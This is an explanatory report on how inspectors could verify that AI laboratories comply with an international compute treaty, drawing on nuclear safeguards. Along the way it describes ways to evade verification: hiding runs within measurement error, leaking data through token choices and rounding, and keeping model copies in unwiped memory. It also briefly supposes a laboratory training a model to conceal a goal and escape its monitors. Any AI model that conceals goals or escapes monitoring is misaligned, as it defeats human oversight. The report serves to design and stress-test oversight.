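Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips that each have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days (2.592 million seconds). If the declared jobs add up to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the remaining 9 × 10²³ needs an explanation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this exercise compute accounting. Ideally, the declared work would add up to everything the chips did.

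If inspectors can estimate the total with an error of 2%, the error is 2.07 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same 5% false alarm rate and 95% detection rate as before, the smallest gap they could reliably detect would be 3.29 times that error, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. This is below the MIRI draft's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but seven runs at its lower limit for existing models would fit into the gap.

An operator in a hurry would be easier to catch. If the whole laboratory switched to a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the run would take 2.9 days and leave a gap of nearly five standard deviations in the month's accounts. But inspectors who closed the accounts monthly might not find the gap until after the model was finished. An operator who kept the prohibited work to 7 × 10²³ FLOP a month would need about 44 days for the same run, and no single month's accounts would clearly reveal it. The IAEA likewise distinguishes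 the abrupt diversion of a significant quantity from a protracted one, in which small amounts accumulate. Inspectors need to close the accounts often to catch an abrupt diversion in time, and they need accuracy over a long period to catch a protracted one.

Frequent accounting should be easier for chips than for plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues note that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, which rules out doing one every week. A laboratory's job records and meter readings are already digital, so it could draw up a balance every night, but someone would still have to act on it. British and European officials stated in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully operational at Thorp, a reprocessing plant in England. A few years later, a pipe there leaked for eight months before anyone noticed the loss, which first showed up in the accounts. By then, the spilled liquid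 contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium.

Random and systematic errors grow differently over a year. Random errors vary from month to month and partly cancel out, so their total after twelve months is only about 3.5 times one month's error (the square root of twelve). A systematic error, such as a meter that always reads slightly low, has the same effect each month, so its total is twelve times as large. The table shows the smallest gap that inspectors could reliably detect in three cases, each with a total error of 2% a month.

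| Source of the 2% monthly error | After 30 days | After 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely random | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1.6% random and 1.2% systematic | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Entirely systematic | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

In the mixed case, the systematic part is smaller in any month, but it accounts for most of the uncertainty by the end of the year. More readings from the same meter wouldn't help. Inspectors would have to test the meter against a known standard or install a second one of a different type.

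Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement should make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. In this example, a run that stayed within the margin of error would take about 15 times as long as one that used the whole laboratory openly. To raise that to 100 times, inspectors would have to reduce their monthly error from 2% to 0.3%. The IAEA expects an error of 0.3% from factories that make uranium fuel, so the standard isn't unreasonable, but uranium can be weighed, unlike computation.

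Idle chip time cannot be saved for later, and prohibited computation leaves nothing behind in the chip. At Tokai, by contrast, the plutonium was still in the equipment, and the operator could take the equipment apart to find it. Nobody can measure computation after it has happened, so instruments have to record it as it happens.

Misuse is also easier to repeat with chips. A thief who steals a kilogram of plutonium has to come back to get more, whereas a chip can be used for prohibited work every night without leaving its rack. Even with a perfect chip inventory, inspectors would therefore know only how much computing was possible.

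### How hard were the chips working?

A total error of 2% would be hard to achieve, because data sheets don't list utilisation. Engineers calculate it from the speed of the job. They multiply the tokens processed per second per chip by the FLOP needed for each token, then divide by the chip's peak speed. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token in training. If each chip processes 950 tokens a second, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵.

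Forty per cent is a common target, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends exceeding it in training, but real runs can fall far below it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a large training run once it was running steadily, and 18% on average, because the chips needed time to warm up after each restart. If inspectors assumed 40% for an honest laboratory that achieved 18%, their balance would show 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP missing in a month, even though that computation never took place. The false shortfall would be more than five times the MIRI draft's limit.

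Another difficulty is deciding what to count. In one run on 256 chips, described in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), the training software reported a utilisation of 26% while the chips' counters indicated 34%. Most of the difference arose because the chips were discarding intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again later, and the software hadn't counted the repeated work. When the engineers included it, the software's figure rose to 33%. Inspectors who compared the first two figures would have thought that almost a quarter of the computation was undeclared.

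A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) puts the peak of a recent Nvidia chip at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. It measures training in a 4-bit format against that peak, and notes that the resulting utilisation can exceed 100%. A declaration would have to name the format, and inspectors would have to check it.

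Some of these problems disappear if inspectors account for chip-hours instead of FLOP. The laboratory in the example has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator would log each one as spent on a job, on maintenance or idle, and would try to show that too few remain for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this form of argument. An inefficient laboratory could then pass, because its chips would count as busy even if they ran slowly.

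Inspectors would still need to know whether a job that occupied a chip for ten hours needed all ten. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists one strict approach, assuming that declared work ran efficiently. The operator would then have to explain any extra time. This seems reasonable for a large training run that engineers have spent weeks optimising, but it would be harsh on a small research team trying out new code, and such work might be most of what a licensed laboratory does. Re-running part of a job would give a better estimate of the time the whole job needs.

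### What power meters and other sensors add

The counters that report utilisation are inside chips that the operator controls, so inspectors would like an independent reading. Because every operation uses energy, they could measure power with their own sealed meter on the power cable. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, there is no simple way to convert such measurements into a chip's rate of computation. Power follows utilisation reasonably well only while arithmetic is the bottleneck. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains, a chip waiting for data from memory can look busy while its utilisation falls.

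*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much undeclared work a facility could do before its metered energy use exceeded what the declared work could plausibly have used. The answer depends on how precisely inspectors know the energy each operation uses. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format.

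Even when inspectors knew the declared format, the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in the declared format, and other formats may be faster.) This is a worst case, in which every uncertainty favours the operator at once, but in an actual test hidden work amounting to 41% of capacity left the energy total unchanged. Kimpson and colleagues then worked out how much additional knowledge would help:

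- If inspectors can also re-run the declared work and measure its energy, the limit falls to 34%.
- If they can assume that the hidden work resembles the real AI workloads tested, it falls to about 7%.
- If they also have a tighter estimate of the power that the chip uses apart from computing, it falls to about 6%.

All three steps require inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and they have no usable method for finding it today. Without the clock speed, re-running the work hardly helps, and the limit stays near 100%. The tests were also run on single chips and relied on the chips' own energy readings. Even if 6% held for the 10,000-chip laboratory, that would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, still above the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

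By the same analysis, a chip fully occupied with declared work has no room for anything else, so the difficulty lies in partly used machines. Using a meter to confirm that a rack is drawing no power is also much easier than using one to work out what a running rack calculated. The licence could therefore require the operator to switch off chips between jobs and let inspectors seal them. For the 256 chips with twenty spare days, this would be inexpensive, although researchers would lose the freedom to start a quick test outside working hours.

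Sensors can also help identify the type of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clipped a current probe to a chip's power supply and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Training was especially recognisable when the chip updated the model's weights. A meter for a whole data centre gives much less detail. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), five test loads that involved no training used power in a rhythm similar to that of training, and every method tried classified them as training in at least 97% of cases.

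Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that suits a facility that declares its workloads. He recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work and had software flag anything that didn't match, so the software needed no examples of cheating. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. It caught all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

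That is a strong result for one chip running a small model. On 10,000 chips, the same rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so an inspectorate would need some way to combine alarms before following up on them. The baseline recording is another weak point. If it leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which inspectors would at least notice, but if it is contaminated, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor on known training would expose some of these failures but not all, according to Kimpson, so the inspectorate would have to supervise the recording.

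The larger limitation is that a licensed laboratory is allowed to train models, and a prohibited run may draw current in the same way as a permitted one. The sensors could show that chips declared idle were training, or that a job ran longer than logged. Inspectors would have to examine the job itself to find out which model the chips were training and on what data.

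## Re-running declared work to check that it happened as stated

The most direct way for inspectors to check a job is to repeat part of its calculation, which is called re-execution, or replay for short. An operator who claims to have trained a certain checkpoint with certain code and data can supply all three, and inspectors can rerun a few steps to see whether they get the same numbers. This needs far less compute than the original run because inspectors repeat only small pieces, which they choose at random once the operator can no longer change its records.

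### From a sealed record to a replay

The hypothetical laboratory that studies deception declared a run of 190 billion tokens through a model with 70 billion weights. If it processes 4 million tokens in each training step, the run has 47,500 steps. A check would go like this:

1. During the run, the operator logs the data and results of each step and computes a cryptographic commitment to them. Every 500 steps it also saves a checkpoint.
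2. When the run ends, the operator combines all the commitments into one short code and gives it to the inspectorate. This seals the record of every step.
3. The inspectorate picks steps with a random number that neither side could have predicted.
4. The operator brings the records of those steps into a secured cluster, where inspectors check them against the commitments. Inspectors then load the last checkpoint before each chosen step and run the training forward. To check step 20,137, they would start from step 20,000 and repeat 137 steps.
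5. They compare their result with the operator's record. Depending on the rules, every digit has to match, or the two results have to agree within a set tolerance.

The records have to be sealed before inspectors randomly choose which steps to re-run. An operator who knew the choice in advance could do those steps honestly and make up the rest.

A checkpoint for this purpose must contain the weights, the training software's running averages of its recent adjustments, its place in the data and the state of its random number generator. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that leaving any of these out can change the later steps even when the saved weights look plausible. At about 14 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint of this model would take up nearly a terabyte, and the run would need 95 of them. Five hundred steps would have taken the laboratory's 256 chips about 2.3 hours, so a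 replay cluster of 16 similar chips would need about a day and a half to repeat them. Saving checkpoints more often would shorten the replays but use more storage.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for developers to show that they had done the work of training a model. Their method stores intermediate states and prioritises recomputing the steps that changed the weights most. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted this approach to check compliance with rules on large training runs. In his scheme, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) summarises, the developer provides a transcript of the training, and a neutral cluster trusted by both sides checks that it would have produced the declared weights. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that partial re-running of this kind was still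 one to five years away.

By November 2026 the basic procedure worked on small jobs. Xia and colleagues designed theirs for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model, that is, to train a finished model further. On a model with 7 billion weights, a random audit exposed a false report of how much one step had changed the weights. Targeted checks also exposed skipped steps and false reports of the model's error. In separate experiments, the team repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every digit of the results matched. However, these runs trained only a small set of added weights, and the auditor could see the model and the data, access that a state's leading laboratory would hardly allow.

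### How many pieces to check

Inspectors can sample records in much the same way as chips. If a share f of the records is false and they check k of them at random, their chance of catching at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues use 3,200 checks, which raises the chance to 96%. As with chips, the number of checks needed barely increases with the total number of records.

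The formula also works if the two numbers are swapped. If inspectors check 0.1% of all records and 3,000 are false, they again have a 95% chance of catching at least one. With 300 false records the chance falls to 26%, and with 30 it falls to 3%.

Re-running declared work makes a large prohibited run easy to catch if the operator disguises it as something else. The laboratory with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 694,000, nearly a tenth of the total. If the operator logged those hours as inference, inspectors who replayed just 30 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95% chance of finding a falsely logged one.

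Short runs are harder to sample. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random checks on a run of 200 steps have only a 5% chance of finding a bad step if there is one, and a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. To improve these odds, they ranked the steps by how unusual the operator's own figures looked and checked the unusual ones more often. In their tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the top-ranked group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the size of each adjustment), but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. For the same chance of directly selecting a bad step, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests but raised it by 38% in a test with skipped steps. The savings also depended on the auditors knowing what kind of cheating to expect. An operator could smooth its figures to look ordinary, so an inspectorate would be wise to keep most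 of its checks purely random.

Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that wants to remain a member of the agreement, because a cheat has to escape every check. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) bases a whole inspection system on this reasoning. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. That gain might be very large for a government that thinks superintelligence would win it everything, and the inspectorate would then need to check more.

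This arithmetic applies only when the log contains a false record, and an operator can avoid creating one by leaving a job out. The operator can also overstate how long a real job took, so inspectors should time their replays and use those times in the compute balance.

### Why the last digit matters

Two runs of the same program can give slightly different results, even when the work was declared honestly, because chips round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the chip adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI model adds up billions of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is processing together (the batch size).

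If inspectors don't know the order, they have to accept answers that are nearly right. According to Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, an operator could exploit that tolerance to hide messages in the differences or slip unreported requests into a batch. The differences can be large. In his tests, major updates to the software libraries shifted a model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

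The same tests suggest that most of this apparent randomness has a cause that an operator can record. Cankaya got results that were identical down to the last bit when he used the same type of chip, software, number format and batch size, and divided the model among chips in the same way. This held even on different physical cards rented from different companies. The only real source of randomness he found was a type of instruction that lets parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish, and it appeared only in some software for compressed models. The batch size was the only condition that changed while a model was running, so logging it would add one whole number to the record of each pass through the model.

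Inspectors might not even need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip, and he tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. He did not try to make the program fast. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) removes another obstacle by reconstructing how Nvidia's closed library for matrix multiplication orders its additions. The reconstruction matched the library's results bit for bit on three recent types of chip.

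Another approach is to make the software give the same answer whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released software of this kind in 2025, and estimates of what it costs vary widely:

- *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives the company's reported overhead as under 5% for a complete system that combines training and inference.
- Cankaya puts the loss of speed in the 2025 work at about 20%.
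- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and 34.35% for LMSYS's own improved one.
- *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

These figures come from different programs doing different work, so they don't contradict one another. The trend is encouraging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports only minimal overhead for software that makes both training and inference repeatable. Companies like repeatable software because it makes bugs easier to find. For a licensed laboratory, even a 35% slowdown might be acceptable, because it has no customers waiting for answers and its licence could require repeatable software.

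Training is harder to repeat than inference because each step depends on all the steps before it. A critic who commented on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* pointed out that one unrepeatable component, from the data pipeline to the links between chips, breaks an exact replay, and that any software update might introduce one. Exact replay may still be achievable, since LMSYS reports that two independent training runs on a model with 8 billion weights produced identical curves. But a replay cluster of 16 chips would also have to add numbers in the same order as the 256 chips in the original run, and no published test has yet checked a run across thousands of chips this way.

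For an experiment with an autonomous system, the operator would also have to log every reply the model receives when it runs code or reads its simulated mailbox. The model's next step depends on those replies, so without them inspectors would be re-running a different experiment.

### Catching work that nobody declared

Replay checks only the records that inspectors have, so they also need a way to notice missing ones. One way is to record everything that enters and leaves the chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. It would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and compute commitments to the traffic as it passed. The inspectorate would receive only the commitments, and the operator would keep the traffic itself. Later, inspectors could pick a commitment at random and ask for the matching data. If the declared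 work couldn't account for those data, inspectors would know that something else had been running.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics in this design. A passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectorate, so the operator can confirm that only commitments leave. Other parts of the device overwrite unused fields in each data packet and release packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide a message in the padding or the timing. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the overwriting needs. Nobody had built a demonstration device when Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

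The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with the best statistical checks, an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and that the operator controls every answer. The main practical reason to replay work exactly, down to the last digit, is that it would close most of this leak.

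Taps work better in a commercial data centre than in a laboratory. A hidden job in a commercial data centre is useless until its results leave the building by cable. In a laboratory, the researchers work beside the machines, and the most valuable result might be a better training method, short enough to carry out on a sheet of paper. A tap around the computing hall would still capture the data and checkpoints that go in and out. To watch the training itself, inspectors would need taps on the much faster links between chips. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, those links carry so much traffic that inspectors would probably have to sample it.

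Wiping memory can also catch undeclared work, or at least ruin it. An operator who secretly trains a model only at night has to store the half-finished model somewhere during the day. If inspectors have every memory chip and disk in the hall overwritten at once, and then let the operator reload only declared files, the hidden training run has to start again.

Amodo Design, the hardware firm with the one-rack pilot, has tried this. Its *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which inspectors send the machine a starting number, from which it calculates enough data to fill its whole memory. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a thousandth of a second for each answer. That is long enough to look up a value but too short to recalculate it, so a machine that answers correctly must have stored the data and can have little room for anything else.

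The engineers began with a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a playing card, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. They then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to a tray of newer GB200 chips. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 terabytes of disk as well would take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. A laboratory that did this once a week would lose about 14% of its working time with the disks included and 0.4% without them. Keeping the disks in a separate room, where inspectors could control what went back to the chips, would therefore make sense.

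Some memory is always left unwiped because the wiping program has to be stored somewhere. Amodo Design aims to keep this below one gigabyte. If that is the figure for each tray of four chips, 10,000 chips would have about 2.5 terabytes of unwiped memory. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 140 gigabytes, so a dishonest operator could spread many copies across the trays unless inspectors also checked the unwiped memory.

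### Who runs the replay?

A replay cluster handles the operator's most valuable secrets, and its results could implicate a government in breaking a treaty. Shavit assumes that both sides can trust the same neutral cluster. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more pessimistic, citing three decades in which nuclear arms control researchers tried to build electronics that rivals could both trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have since looked for methods that don't require both sides to trust the same machine. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three, which differ in whose chips re-run the work and who controls the room around them.

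| Arrangement | What the inspectorate must trust | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate's chips, in an enclosure that the operator controls | Its own chips | That the enclosure lets no secrets out |
| The operator's chips, in an enclosure that the inspectorate controls | That nobody can feed the chips the right answers | Its own chips, and that the enclosure contains no hidden way to spy on them |
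| A zero-knowledge proof, with no shared cluster | The mathematics, and that the commitments cover what the chips really did | That the proof reveals nothing else |

If the re-run uses the inspectorate's chips, inspectors can trust the result, but the operator has to let outside hardware read its model weights. The enclosure around that hardware then has to be nearly perfect, because a few leaked bits could matter.

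The operator will be more comfortable if it supplies the chips for the re-run itself. Inspectors can accept this if they keep the operator's declared answer off the machine. They supply the inputs, wait for the result and compare it with the declared answer on a simple device of their own. Without the declared answer, a machine that has been tampered with can pass only by doing the calculation, unless someone has stored the answers in it beforehand, and wiping its memory first would remove them. Two rivals would find this arrangement easier to agree on first, because the inspectorate needs to control only the room and the comparing device.

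The June working paper by Cankaya of MIRI combines these ideas in one design. Taps capture the traffic, and the operator keeps a list of what each stretch contains. When inspectors challenge a commitment, the matching data go into an isolated room in the operator's building, so no secrets leave the site, even in encrypted form. The room holds at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the commitment, repeats the calculation and produces its own verdict. Nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts agree. The installation might fit in three server racks.

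This design would let rivals check each other without agreeing on whose chips to trust. It treats a missing record as an outright failure by the operator, but a mismatched result or a disagreement between clusters leads to an investigation, because a faulty chip could cause either. The design is a working draft, published partly to attract criticism. It doesn't cover how to install the equipment securely or what an investigation would involve, and it relies on guards and inspections to keep people from bypassing the taps.

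### Proofs that reveal nothing

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing its private inputs. The operator could prove that a committed model had produced a certain output without showing inspectors the weights. But these proofs are slow to generate. One early system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove a calculation of 189 million operations, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The same cores could do the calculation itself in less than a thousandth of a second, so the proof took millions of times as long.

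Newer systems are much faster. One called zkLLM proved a pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds on a single A100 chip. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 0.4 seconds on that chip at 40% of its peak speed, so the proof takes around 2,000 times as long. That is still far too slow to prove everything. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists zero-knowledge proofs of inference as needing more research, and finds that none of the four vendors it examined sells them.

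Proving only a sample of requests keeps the computation manageable. The working paper describes a hypothetical fleet of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. If 100 extra chips only produced proofs, they could cover about 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take about ten times as many chips, if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

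*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling within a single answer. The operator commits to every intermediate value in the calculation and reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. This avoids the hundreds of seconds a full proof takes, but gives statistical evidence rather than a complete proof.

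A licensed laboratory would also need proofs of training, which will take longer to develop. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months and would slow training by less than 10%. Their design would prove the rounded arithmetic that chips actually perform, whereas earlier systems replaced it with whole-number approximations. They also list 13 open problems, so the 36-month estimate is tentative. An inspectorate that had to start work in 2027 would have to use replay clusters, and could switch to proofs later if it had kept the commitments.

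### Testing a system by attacking it

Most of these components have worked only when run by people who wanted them to work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an attempt to change that. Lucid, a company that develops verification technology, is installing its equipment in a computing cluster at a government-funded research institute, where it will run alongside the institute's normal work. The institute will then try to defeat it. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the two sides will agree before testing starts on how to publish the results, including any failures.

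The first version covers two servers with eight H100s each. It is meant to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The attackers will try to fake the power readings, forge the chips' identity certificates, swap parts of the servers' internal software and smuggle data through the network. Over 18 months, Lucid aims to estimate computation from power with an error of at most 10%, and to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed limit. An error of 2% already left room for prohibited work in the monthly compute balance, so even if Lucid meets its 10% target, the estimate will not be accurate enough for a licensed laboratory.

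Lucid Computing's first version doesn't include replay. The company plans to build trial replay systems for its partners' clusters, and it cites a status report by Amodo that explains why they are needed. Recomputation algorithms have made significant progress, but Amodo rates the security of replay servers and the checks on installed taps as not on track, and nobody has started testing replay systems by attacking them. Lucid says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

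### A perfect match can still be a violation

Suppose a laboratory licensed to study deception trains its model to conceal a goal, then uses the same data to make the model better at escaping its monitors. It logs every step truthfully. Inspectors replay a hundred segments, and all of them match the logged results exactly. This confirms that the run took place as stated, but not that the licence allowed it.

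The people who build these systems acknowledge that a replay can confirm a declaration is accurate without showing that the work was compliant. Xia and colleagues do not try to detect harmful training data if the operator committed to it beforehand, because a replay would reproduce the same harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also treats accuracy and compliance as separate goals, and adds that somebody still has to work out whether the technical rules serve their purpose.

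Replay makes it possible to check compliance. Without it, an operator could give reviewers harmless data and a harmless model and hide the real ones. After a successful replay, reviewers know that the files they were given are the ones the chips used, and they can read the data, test the model and question the researchers about both.

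## Resident inspectors

Inspectors can't use a replay to question a researcher or to notice what never got into a file, so an inspectorate also needs people on site. Visiting inspectors can do some of this work, but a resident inspector, who works at one site for months or years, can do it every day.

The most obvious advantage of resident inspectors is that they would be in the building during even a short training run, though that doesn't guarantee they would notice anything. The laboratory with 10,000 chips needs 2.9 days for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so one surprise visit a month would have only about a one-in-ten chance of falling within those days.

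To notice unusual activity, inspectors need to know what a normal day looks like. If technicians wheel a rack out of a hall at seven in the evening, a visiting inspector can't tell whether that is unusual. A resident might know that repairs in that hall happen in the morning and that the team using it is away at a conference. Residents also have time for casual conversation, and an engineer who would never write to an international body might mention a concern over lunch. The drawbacks are the expense of salaries and housing, friction with the host, and the risk that inspectors will gradually adopt the operator's view.

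### Thirteen years outside a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a Hercules plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Both teams arrived on 2 July 1988, and the monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

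The inspectors could patrol the fence and check what came out of the gate, but they could not enter the factory. Their job at Votkinsk was difficult because the plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages differed in length, at 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25, so the Americans were looking for a 20-centimetre difference in a missile that was sealed in a canister inside a railcar.

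To find a disguised SS-20, the inspectors could choose a missile at random eight times a year and have its canister opened. They could also pass every suitable railcar through CargoScan, a large X-ray machine. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one had been a disguised SS-20, the eight openings alone would have had only a 10% chance of exposing it.

Daily life was dull and confined. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Phyllis Sanders, a nurse with the American team, described 12-hour shifts watching traffic from a small metal building. Thirty people lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave, were often refused, and always had an escort when they went out. Most of the team worked for a contractor, Hughes, which sent 23 engineers, technicians, linguists, medical staff and chefs. A few military officers led the inspections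 and dealt with the Soviets.

In Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, the Soviets checked large cargo with a measuring tape and a rod. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported four cameras there and 28 at Votkinsk. The Soviet inspectors had the better housing, an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The complex cost $1.6 million, which the treaty required the inspecting side to pay.

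The worst dispute concerned CargoScan, the X-ray machine. American experts declared it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials then objected to its tape storage, operating procedures and radiation safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked. On 9 March the Soviets announced they were taking it away. The American commander protested, ordered photographs and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more railcars left that day with only a manual inspection.

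Secretary of State James Baker then complained to his Soviet counterpart, and a team of experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of March the scanner was in use under revised procedures. The inspectors had been at the gate for 20 months by then, and the US government had never considered the monitoring fully operational without the scanner.

An AI inspectorate couldn't rely on watching the gate, which was the main feature of this arrangement. That was enough for missiles because a missile has to leave the factory by road or rail to be of any use. A prohibited training run happens entirely inside the building, and someone could carry the resulting model out on a small drive, so residents at a licensed laboratory would need to go inside.

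The handling of the dispute is easier to copy. The treaty let the Americans open a canister as a crude substitute when the better instrument was unavailable, and a standing commission in Geneva dealt with questions of compliance. Operators and inspectors at an AI laboratory will also disagree about instruments. A paused job can wait as easily as a railcar, so the licence could require in advance that a disputed job stop, with its checkpoint under seal, until the two sides agree.

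### Round-the-clock presence at reprocessing plants

The IAEA keeps inspectors inside large reprocessing plants while the plants are running, because the accounts alone can't reveal the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. The inspectors take samples, check that instruments read correctly, review camera recordings and compare the day's transfers with the operator's figures.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement limits how much routine inspection such a plant must accept:

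maximum person-days a year = 30 × √E

Here E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is larger, and for plutonium it is the weight in kilograms. A person-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector. For the roughly 8,000 kg a year at Rokkasho, the ceiling is about 2,700 person-days. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock for a year takes 1,095 person-days, so the agency could keep two there with some time left over.

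The amount of inspection a plant has to accept grows with the square root of its size, so a plant four times as large has to accept only twice as much. That would be a poor rule for AI, because a laboratory with four times as many chips can finish a prohibited run in a quarter of the time and therefore needs more frequent inspections.

Inspectors are only part of the staff. *Human and Financial Resources*, from Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, lists 160 employees and a budget of $30 million a year for its Tokyo headquarters and its centres at Tokai and Rokkasho. Of those employees, 30 are qualified inspectors and 40 are chemical analysts. The budget does not include the IAEA's own spending. According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the agency and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho plant itself since 2005. At an AI facility, the engineers who run the replay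 cluster would fill the chemists' role, and an inspectorate that budgeted only for inspectors would have far too little money.

### Do residents find more, or grow too close?

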